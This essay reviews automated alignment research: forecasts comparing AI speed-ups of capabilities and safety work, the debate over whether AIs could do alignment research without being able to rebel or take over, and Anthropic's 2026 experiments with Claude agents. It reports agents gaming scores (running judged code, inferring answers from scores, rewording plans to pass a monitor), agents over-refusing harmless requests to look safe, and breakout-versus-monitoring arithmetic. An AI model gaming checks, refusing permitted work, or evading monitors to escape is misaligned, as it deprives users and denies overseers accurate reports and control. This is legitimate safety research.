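Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that capabilities researchers try to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers must show that it won't do something, even under pressure. One success is enough to establish an ability. But to be 95% sure that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a thousand cases, a developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for one in a million, about three million. Even then, the result would hold only for situations like those tested.

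Navaie adds that average performance matters much less for safety than the worst case. A score of 99.9% would be excellent on most benchmarks, but a safety researcher needs to know what happened in the other 0.1%. Aviation regulators can ask for extremely low rates of catastrophic failure because aircraft have long operating records and well-understood ways of failing. Advanced AI has neither, so Navaie uses aviation as an analogy and doesn't propose a numerical target.

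All this means alignment research needs more checking, and the field has little practice at it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie assessed all ten alone, and with so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. Still, the field seems to check human work rarely, and it will have to change that before it can check much larger amounts of AI work.

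These arguments apply most directly to the acceleration of capabilities research. Lermen extends them to misuse, because training on tasks with clear scores can also produce dangerous skills closely related to the ones a developer wants. For example, a model that is good at defending computer systems is often good at attacking them. The arguments apply less directly to escape from human control, because they require faster capabilities research to produce an AI able to escape before alignment research has found a reliable way to make it not want to.

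### A forecast with numbers

The online post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to turn such arguments into a forecast. Its author asks which areas of AI research will first see a tenfold speed-up from AI, making ten years of progress in one. In the scenario the author wants to avoid, capabilities research reaches that point in 2030 and alignment research in 2032.

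Two years would be a long lag. Lermen cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Combined with the growth in computing capacity, this doubles effective computing power every 3.7 months. At that rate, effective computing power would grow more than eightyfold in two years, even if automated research didn't speed it up.

The post scores ten research areas from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors. A higher score means that AI should be able to speed up the area more easily. Five areas count as safety: interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control (getting useful work from AI that may be scheming), and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other five count as capabilities: pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, training data, efficiency, and agent scaffolding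 (the software that lets a model act as an agent). Each area's result is a weighted average of its seven scores.

For alignment theory, with the factors in the order task length, engineering rather than insight, data, feedback, low need for compute, scheming and commercial incentive, the sum is:

(1.0 × 2.12 + 1.5 × 1.50 + 0.2 × 3.00 + 2.5 × 1.38 + 2.5 × 10.00 + 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.88) ÷ 8.6 = 34.76 ÷ 8.6 = 4.04

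This is the lowest of the ten results, and agent scaffolding has the highest, at 7.35. The five safety areas average 5.21 and the five capabilities areas 6.45. The table breaks this gap down by factor, using averages calculated from the post's scores. The last column shows the difference between the two averages, multiplied by the factor's weight. A positive number favours capabilities research.

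| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +10.18 |
| Low need for compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −9.06 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +3.23 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +2.96 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +2.59 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.71 |
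| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.05 |

The forecast depends mostly on feedback and compute, which have opposite and nearly equal effects. Removing feedback from the model shrinks the gap between the averages from 1.24 to 0.08. Removing scheming only shrinks it to 0.94, so the forecast does not depend on AI being untrustworthy.

The best reply to the forecast also rests on compute. If capabilities research is held back more by a lack of computing power than by a shortage of researchers, adding many AI researchers will help it less than it helps safety research. With the other weights fixed, the two averages tie when the weight on compute rises from 2.5 to about 5.4, or from 29% to 47% of the total weight. That change is large but not absurd, because compute is likely to become the scarcer resource as AI makes research labour cheap, and its weight should then rise. But the author notes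 that AI researchers might also find ways to get more out of the same compute, by designing better experiments or making training more efficient. AI researchers also need compute to run, and companies decide how much of it goes to safety.

The exact figures don't deserve much weight. The author spent about a week on the project, and scored each area after skimming papers from it and reading AI-written reports on its researchers' daily work. For the balance between insight and engineering, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from late 2025, rate ten papers per area. They also averaged their own scores with scores from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving their own five-eighths of the weight, which is why the figures have decimals. The chatbots' scores are not an independent check, since the chatbots were probably trained on many of the same arguments about why alignment is hard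 to automate. The author describes their own model as highly uncertain and invites readers to put in their own numbers.

A weighted average may also be the wrong kind of model for alignment theory. Theory gets 25 of its 34.76 points for needing almost no compute, which offsets a very low score on feedback. But theory that nobody can check might be worth very little, in which case the model overrates it. The averages also don't measure how much sooner one field would speed up than the other, and they weight all ten areas equally. Someone who thinks theory is nearly irrelevant to alignment could leave it out, which raises the safety average to 5.50.

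One commenter pointed out that the scores rest on the assumption that capabilities research needs less taste and creativity than alignment research. All five capabilities areas are about improving the current kind of language model, and none covers the sort of research that produced the transformer, the design these models are built on. The author agreed that the forecast matters less if progress comes from a new approach. Feedback in capabilities research could also get worse over time. As models become able to do projects that last weeks, researchers will need longer and more expensive tests to tell whether a change improved a model.

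### How people might change the order

The post's author thinks safety research lags furthest behind on feedback, and proposes making more safety problems scorable. Researchers could train models to have known flaws and measure how well different methods find or fix them. They could also build simulated settings in which one team tries to get sabotage past another. This answers part of the argument from undetected errors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that when agents work on failures with established benchmarks, their fixes are judged by an objective score rather than by a fallible human.

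Someone still has to decide whether the score measures the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents design the metrics themselves, a flaw in one metric will spread to all the research that uses it. Better feedback alone may not be enough. In the seven-factor model, the overall averages would tie only if safety research's average feedback score rose to about 7.7, slightly higher than that of capabilities research.

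Another proposal is for people to write detailed research plans now, so that future agents need less insight. People would do the conceptual work and leave the engineering, which AI is already good at, to agents. This would also help with a complaint in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, that nobody has agreed on what automated alignment researchers would do. But the post also compares alignment to an excavation where people may find bedrock under the sand. If the remaining problems need ideas that nobody has had, the plans wouldn't cover them, and agents would need the insight that the plans were meant to supply.

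AI companies could also give safety researchers a head start. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that a developer could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities, and could commit a fixed share of its compute to automated safety work. That month would produce ten months of ordinary progress if the model sped safety research up tenfold, but little more than one month's progress if researchers couldn't yet get much out of it. Companies would also have to wait while their competitors might not, and Lermen expects most of them to use any spare time for capabilities.

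Bowkis and colleagues want more research on how to check research. They would test oversight methods on questions with known answers, such as those from finished research projects too recent for a model to have seen in training. One team could hide errors in a set of papers, and another could try to find them with AI help. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new results, which developers could score by how well a separate agent can use them to predict the original findings. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about.

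Several of these measures could also speed up capabilities research, as the post's author acknowledges. Tools that make safety experiments easier to run often do the same for other experiments. One reply to Lermen's post argues that this matters less than it seems, because companies are already automating capabilities research as fast as they can. On that view, expecting alignment research to fall behind is a reason to start automating it as soon as possible.

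## The view that no useful interval exists

Carlsmith argues that an AI able to take control would also be able to do top-level alignment research, so *A* comes no later than *C*. Some researchers think an AI able to solve alignment would already be able to defeat the people it was working for, so *C* comes no later than *A*. If both claims are true, the two abilities arrive together, which leaves no time to do the research.

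Joe Rogero defends this view in *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence of posts that grew out of his responses to reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He ends the sequence by predicting that nobody will get docile, brilliant AIs before solving alignment. *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (Rogero, 2025) is the post that most directly addresses which abilities will arrive first.

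### The case against a sweet spot

The post starts from a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt imagines AIs that do what their developer wants and outperform top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work done on a computer. Rogero asks what would happen if AIs this capable were misaligned. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that humanity has basically lost at that point, and a more than 90% chance that AIs able to solve alignment are smart enough to wonder why they should.

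He gives the second number because he thinks the job requires self-knowledge. Any set of instructions contains conflicts. An AI that asked a human about every trade-off would get nothing done, and an AI told to ask only about substantial ones would have to know what people consider substantial. If it can work that out, it is good at reconciling competing values, and it would probably also be good at understanding its own. It would also do the equivalent of years of thinking about what motivates AIs, so it is unlikely to overlook its own motives.

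Weaker AIs might not notice that they are misaligned, but Rogero doubts that they could do alignment research. He quotes a colleague who expects "slightly superhuman" AIs to be stumped, work against their developers, be confidently wrong, or visibly fail to make progress. One reader asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a model called Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile. Rogero replied that Agent-3 also fails to align its successor, as he would expect.

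Weaker AIs might be confidently wrong because training on human approval exploits the flaws in human judgment. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, would have this problem as much as a more optimistic organisation would.

Rogero accepts that a sweet spot might exist in principle, but gives AI companies only a 2% chance of finding one and staying in it. He thinks it would be small and hard to hit with today's imprecise methods, and that the leading companies would overshoot it.

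His sweet spot is narrower than Carlsmith's. The 2% is for an AI that can solve alignment but fails to notice and act on its own misalignment. Carlsmith's definition also covers an AI that knows it is misaligned and wants to rebel but couldn't succeed. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, raised this difference in reply to Rogero. He does not expect misaligned AIs to be unaware of their misalignment, and hopes to get useful work out of them anyway. Rogero answered that an AI smart enough to solve alignment could probably also escape the controls meant to contain it, but said he had not yet studied them in depth.

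### Why research ability might be dangerous in itself

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with very little access to the world would not find it hard to build up overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. His usual example is an AI that designs molecular machines, orders the parts by email and persuades someone to mix them. On this account, an AI's research ability is its route to power, and keeping it away from weapons or factories would not help much. But the argument applies only to systems with "sufficiently high cognitive powers", so it rules out a useful interval only if useful alignment research takes that much intelligence.

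Soares is more concerned with what research does to an AI's goals. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a write-up of an exchange they had in late 2022, Holden Karnofsky reports that Soares sees deep reasons why it would be dangerous to train an AI to do important research, including alignment research. Carlsmith quotes Karnofsky's account of one such reason, which Soares broadly endorses. Good researchers keep asking what they are trying to achieve and why, and someone who asks this often enough may decide that they never really cared about the goal they started with. An AI that did the same could settle on goals that nobody chose.

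If Soares is right, developers can't get the research ability without creating the conditions for rebellion. Greenblatt accepts part of this. He expects AIs at this level to understand their own drives, so their alignment would have to survive that understanding. He thinks this is probably hard to achieve on purpose but reasonably likely to happen by default. People who ask what their work is for sometimes change their aims, but many decide they still want to do it.

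### Greenblatt's hand-off scenario

Greenblatt agrees that if people handed all safety work to an AI, it could take over, almost by definition. He hopes it won't want to, so his plan does not need an AI that is too weak to rebel. Weaker AIs, still under human control, would do much of the work of making sure that it doesn't want to take over.

He tests this hope with rough numbers for a company that spends 5% of its resources on preventing an AI takeover and never slows down. The milestone is "deferable AI", which is capable enough that people could hand all safety work to it. Deferable AI goes further than Carlsmith's alignment MVP, which people might still supervise.

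Suppose deferable AI arrives five years from now. Greenblatt assumes that AI does not greatly accelerate safety research for the first three years, then makes it 2.5 times as fast in the fourth year and four times as fast in the fifth. This gives 3 + 2.5 + 4 = 9.5 years of safety research in five years.

He puts the chance that deferable AI would be scheming by default at about 40%. He guesses that safety work would lower this to around 15% if the company chose its projects well, and to 25% if it chose as he expects companies to. The AI also needs good judgment on questions that nobody can check. He puts the chance of failing at this, or of never properly attempting the hand-off, at 20% with good choices and 60% with the usual ones. The chance of success with the usual choices is therefore:

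0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30

That is a 70% chance of catastrophe before the hand-off has succeeded. He puts it at about 25% with ideal choices. He later decided the 60% was too pessimistic but did not settle on a replacement.

After a successful hand-off, the AIs must keep their successors aligned while 95% of resources still go to capabilities. Greenblatt guesses that they will find a method that keeps working at higher capability levels if more than 100,000 of them can do 20 years of work, one step after another, before AI becomes three standard deviations more capable. If they run at 40 times human speed, they need:

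20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 years

He thinks it about 65% likely that capabilities will advance that far in less than half a year. But the AIs doing the safety work would improve too. He guesses that they would be worth three times as much after one standard deviation of progress and ten times as much after two. If this continues smoothly, the average over three standard deviations is about nine times, and the time needed falls to:

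20 ÷ (40 × 9) ≈ 0.056 years

This is about three weeks, close to Greenblatt's figure of 0.05 years. He puts the chance of winning this race at about 80%. Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives a 24% chance of overall success with the usual choices and 60% with ideal ones. He expects the real odds to be somewhat better, because people would have other plans and could slow down.

Greenblatt calls the model oversimplified and its central threshold a "really stupid guess". One weakness is that the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment may be related. If capabilities advance slowly because extra thinking produces little progress, extra thinking may also do little for alignment, and the slow scenarios would then be less reassuring than they look.

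Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* covers the second stage in more detail. The central hope is that AIs that start out aligned and wise enough would make their successors more so. It calls the effort needed to stay on this path, relative to the effort put into capabilities, a "tax", which could be negligible or well over 100%. A company that devotes 5% of its effort to safety and 95% to capabilities can cover a tax of only about 5%. If the tax were higher, its AIs would have to gain time, for example by arranging a slowdown. Redwood Research puts the chance of success at perhaps more than 90% if the hand-off starts well and the AIs have about a month's lead over outside threats.

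### Whether partial alignment helps

Rogero thinks that progress on alignment makes capable AI almost no safer until the problem is very nearly solved. In a later post in the sequence, he applies this to Greenblatt's scenario and predicts, with about 70% confidence, that AIs with enough thinking power to solve alignment would also have enough to outwit and defeat humanity. They might do this by slipping changes that nobody understands into their successors, or simply by being much smarter than humans. He thinks it matters little whether 100,000 agents work for 20 years or 10,000 work for 500.

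That 70% leaves a 30% chance that AI could do the work without being able to win. The 70% is a much weaker claim than his 2% estimate that companies will find a sweet spot, even allowing for the narrow definition behind the 2%. The rest of his pessimism comes from the AIs' motives and the companies' haste.

Rogero also objects that if alignment is at least as hard as capabilities and gets a twentieth of the resources, the likely result is a highly capable misaligned AI. Greenblatt suspects that a shortage of computing power will hold back capabilities research more than alignment research. Rogero replies that this difference would have to be several orders of magnitude to make up for both the smaller budget and the harder problem. The budget accounts for only a factor of 19. To reach a factor of a thousand, alignment would also have to be about fifty times harder than capabilities, which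 he may believe but can't infer from the budget.

Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Rogero calls an AI aligned if a superintelligence acting on its values would steer the world much as one acting on our values would, once we had thought those values through. By that standard, he expects people to have done about 0.1% of the necessary work when deferable AI arrives. Greenblatt wants an AI that accepts correction and reliably pursues its developers' aims when they depend on it for safety research. This is a much weaker requirement, which an AI could meet without sharing all our values.

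Rogero answers that any AI with different goals could get more of what it wants by seizing power, so the size of the difference doesn't matter. This follows for an AI that wants as much as possible of something and expects to win, but not for one that mostly wants to do its assigned job properly. Rogero himself says that narrow goals combined with a willingness to accept correction might be enough, though he thinks current methods are far from producing them.

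### How far the skills overlap

Alignment experiments and capabilities research use mostly the same skills, as Leike noted, so a useful interval in which AI can do the first but not the second would be hard to find. An AI trying to escape could also use its ability to write code and work unaided for long stretches to navigate its developer's systems or set itself up on new computers.

Some alignment work also requires hazardous knowledge. To check whether a data centre can hold an AI, somebody has to think of ways out of it. To design a test for deception, they have to predict how a deceiver would try to pass. In remarks that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky lists AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security among the subjects an AI would need to master. He contrasts this with using AI to find ways of making adults more intelligent, which would require mainly biology. (He thinks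 that would probably kill us too.)

Carlsmith concedes that alignment research covers a wider and more dangerous range of topics than most narrow science, and counts this in favour of narrower projects. But most of those projects would need companies to hold back capabilities for a long time, and enhanced human researchers would mostly lack AI's speed and ability to be copied. He adds that frontier models are already trained on internet text about psychology, game theory and computer security, and that avoiding this would mean giving up the usual way of training them. He considers the extra risk from using them on alignment worth taking.

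This answers the worry about knowledge better than the worry about practice. Reading about computer security does not necessarily make a model good at breaking into a well-defended network, but spending months attacking its developer's defences and training on the results might. That skill could then also be misused. Developers could limit this risk by restricting who can use the model, or by leaving the most dangerous tests to people or to a separate model.

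Some alignment research doesn't need such practice. Interpretability depends mainly on machine learning and mathematics, and even Yudkowsky, who generally doubts that people can check an AI's alignment work, thinks they can tell whether interpretability results are good. An AI that specialised in interpretability might be very useful without being especially good at manipulating people. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the alignment problem interpretability can solve.

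### What an uneven profile changes

Yudkowsky's argument is most persuasive for an AI that is good at everything. A real system could be an excellent experimenter and still be bad at getting money, recruiting helpers or recovering when people resist. Carlsmith thinks the claim that an AI would have to be able to take over is much less plausible for an alignment MVP than for a superintelligence.

But unevenness can make things worse if the skill that lags is one that alignment research needs. Suppose an AI's judgment about research directions reaches expert level only after its hacking and persuasion skills are far beyond that level. The AI would already be extremely dangerous by the time it was useful. Greenblatt thinks developers can probably avoid this, especially if they work on the weak skills directly. Redwood Research names learning ability as a possible problem. An AI that learned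 as efficiently as the best people, from far more data than any person sees, would probably become very superhuman in most fields. The post's tentative view is that safety research doesn't require such efficient learning, because AIs can make up for slower learning with more data.

Developers would also need to know that the dangerous skills were behind. A commenter on Rogero's post suggests training one model to be dangerous at something, such as persuasion. If that model fails at it, a model with the same design and computing budget but trained for other work would very probably fail too. The commenter notes that the first model might have failed on purpose.

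Greenblatt's scenario involves more than 100,000 agents, and that many could make up for some of the weaknesses of each. For illustration, suppose that any one attempt to break out has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts works is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each attempt also has a 1 in 100 chance of setting off an alarm, the chance that one succeeds before the first alarm is only about 9%. Having more agents therefore raises the chance of success much more when failures go unnoticed. It helps less if the agents are copies of one model, since they may all miss the same opportunity. But good monitoring is less useful if developers ignore the alarm, or if the agents run the monitoring.

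An AI that does alignment research may not need to escape to be dangerous. Rogero counts an AI as dangerous if it can design a successor that could defeat humanity, and alignment research includes helping to design successors. Such an AI could do lasting damage through its research even if it were poor at hacking and persuasion.

Carlsmith asks whether Einstein could have led physics astray on purpose if his colleagues had been watching for it, and then whether a team of Einsteins could have. He doesn't claim to know, but thinks a saboteur would have much less opportunity in experiments and formal proofs than in verbal argument. If so, developers could safely use a misaligned AI for longer on experimental alignment research than on conceptual work.

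## What AI achieves in alignment research that can be scored

If AI first gets good at work with clear scores, experiments should be among the first parts of alignment research it can do. Researchers at Anthropic tested this twice in 2026. Each time, they gave a team of Claude agents an alignment problem, some computing power and a score to raise, and left the agents to propose methods, write code and run experiments. They call these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs).

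### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which they use as a stand-in for people supervising smarter AI. A weaker model trains a stronger one, which ideally learns the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot responses is better. The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the student had four billion. To score a method, Wen and colleagues measured the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the teacher gets 60% of the judgments right, and that the student would get 80% if it trained on the correct answers. If the student gets *x*% right after learning from the teacher instead, then:

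PGR = (*x* − 60) ÷ (80 − 60)

PGR is 0 for a student that does no better than its teacher and 1 for a student that does as well as it would if trained on the correct answers. With these figures, a PGR of 0.23 means the student gets 64.6% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of them reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. The agents worked in isolated workspaces but shared their findings on a forum and could copy one another's code.

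Most of their methods are easy to understand. One, which scored 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, and then on all of them. A more complex method, which scored 0.93, finds a pattern in the student's internal activity that seems to separate right answers from wrong ones, then gives more weight to examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher. The authors had expected many of the successful approaches to fail.

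The agents did better with a little direction. Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Detailed instructions made the agents do worse. Those that had to follow a fixed series of steps rushed into full experiments, while those that could choose their own steps often ran a small test of an idea first.

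The human baseline is not strong. The two authors tuned existing methods rather than inventing new ones, and if they worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. We can't use the experiment to compare an hour of an agent's work with an hour of a good researcher's, but it shows that a developer can now buy a wide and fairly intelligent search for solutions to this kind of problem for the price of a few weeks of a researcher's time.

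### How well the methods carried over

The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set essentially a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The winning method's score on such data is usually too high, because some of its lead is luck.

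A better test is whether a method works on tasks that the agents weren't trying to improve. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and even the code score was about double what people had managed. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, and these were much less accurate for code.

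Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They report that this method had scored 0.78 and was not the best one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's own summary both describe it as the best. By Wen and colleagues' account, the trial leaves open whether the best method would have worked. The method they tried needed Sonnet 4 to have a clear preference between two responses before training, and its preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they only had the model pick A or B without reasoning first.

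PGR can't be calculated without the correct answers, and a better trial wouldn't change that. The student didn't train on those answers, but the agents used scores calculated from them to decide what to try next. People supervising an AI smarter than themselves won't have the answers to the questions that matter most. They would have to develop a method on questions they can answer and then rely on it for the rest. So the drop from 0.97 to 0.47 on code, and to nothing measurable in production for a related method, is more informative about supervising such an AI than the 0.97 is.

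The hope that weak-to-strong methods will let automation spread to fuzzy work depends on a method working in domains very unlike the one where agents found it, and none has yet done so reliably.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. Others trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score highest, or worked out some of the correct answers from how the score changed between submissions. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified these entries.

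Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove shortcuts from the data, but none of them had predicted the ones the agents found. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

### Fixing ten known failures

The second experiment covered a wider range of problems and had better defences against cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. The ten were sycophancy, deception, power seeking, reward hacking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's rules), and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions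 hidden in material it reads.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected any that broke the rules, which barred agents from training on benchmark questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the target model, and a program the agent couldn't tamper with scored the outcome.

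The score combined three to five benchmarks for the same failure. On each, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions instead of the ordinary average. Suppose a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two jailbreak benchmarks but only 0.05 on a third. The ordinary average is 0.55, which looks respectable. The geometric mean is:

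(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 0.32

If the method makes no progress on the third benchmark, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't get a high score by fixing the model's response to two kinds of jailbreak and ignoring another.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Some of these benchmarks were quite different from the ones the agents were working on. For example, the one for prompt injection tested whether the method also protected a model using tools, and the one for privacy tested whether the method held up on cases under European data protection law.

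Chen and colleagues then chose a method for each failure and tested it with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents a scenario and talks with the model to try to make it misbehave, while another grades the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents practised on. This is much stronger evidence of a real change in behaviour than Wen and colleagues had, though the original models were all small, at two to seven billion parameters.

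The paper first appeared on Anthropic's blog with a title that called these fixes reliable. The current title drops that word and adds "well-characterized", which fairly describes the failures the agents were given, because other people had already identified them, debated their definitions and built tests for them.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of these failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method for a failure they thought they could fix, and the team implemented their proposals. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each researcher received $150.

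The human researchers never got to test their ideas, which is a severe handicap. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its other abilities. The score is a geometric mean, so a method that fails on any one benchmark gets zero even if it does well on the others. A researcher who saw that result would have changed something and tried again, as the agents did.

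The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues accept both criticisms and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the promising methods that agents find.

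On deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. The agents' method also used pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. Proposals from six researchers closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents closed 82%, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

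Chen and colleagues also started thirty runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as thirty that started without one. They suggest that agents may no longer need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these. That seems right for choosing a training method, but the unguided agents still relied on people, since every run began with a survey of published human research. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one technique from the literature. The result is also weak evidence about research taste, because the people who built the benchmarks had already decided which problem was worth solving.

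### Cheating and side effects

An AI monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or worded a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues didn't report any of them as a winning method.

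The true rate could be higher, because the monitor worked partly by reading the agents' reasoning, where they tended to be open about what they were doing. One agent wrote that it would word a description to emphasise how generic its training data was. An agent that kept such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

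The check on other abilities could also miss large drops. It rejected a method only if the model's score on a general test fell by more than chance could explain. With a few hundred questions per test, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A company would hesitate to release a model that had become that much worse at doing what users ask, even if it was more honest.

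### Aligning a stronger model

The trial closest to what Leike and Carlsmith have in mind used a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change the model only by writing training data, and it had to reduce all ten failures at once without making any of them significantly worse.

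In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data. But Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for that audit, whereas Anthropic's full training has to produce good behaviour in many situations the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which a model at that stage would normally receive.

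Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning, and people had already decided what good behaviour would look like. Some Anthropic staff don't think this is a solution. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Singh, *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*).

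### Whether evaluation is now the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, because agents can do much of the rest once they have a measure they can improve but not game. Some of the extra experiments that Chen and colleagues ran allow a reasonable test of this claim, although neither main experiment was designed to test it.

Changing the measure changed the results more than changing who supplied the ideas, as we would expect if the claim is right. Starting from a human idea made no difference, but scoring agents on one benchmark instead of several led to methods that worked poorly on others. A team that tried to improve a single prompt injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. Its method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

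Chen and colleagues repeated this with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. They then tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team hadn't worked on, and the average change was close to zero. A developer who saw only the first results would have thought the problem was largely solved.

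More searching should also help little once the agents have made most of the improvement a measure can show. To check this, Chen and colleagues audited four methods of different rank for each of two failures. The table shows how badly the models behaved on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
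| Trained with a method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. After that, agents kept raising their benchmark scores, but the models behaved hardly any better in conversation. This fits the claim, although four methods per failure is a small sample. The small models may also have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them, in which case a better measure wouldn't have helped.

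The clearest evidence comes from two longer runs on larger models. In each, twelve agents worked for a week to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 out of 100, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The same problem accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The best acceptable attempt got 21.6. On a model with 72 billion parameters, the agents found their best acceptable method 80 hours before the end, and none of their 112 later attempts beat it.

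The agents found that refusing more was the easiest way to look safe. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and added a check. Without it, the same week of work would have produced a model that scored much higher but was much less useful. Shortcuts that nobody foresees will have no such check, and Wen and colleagues' experience suggests that people miss quite a few.

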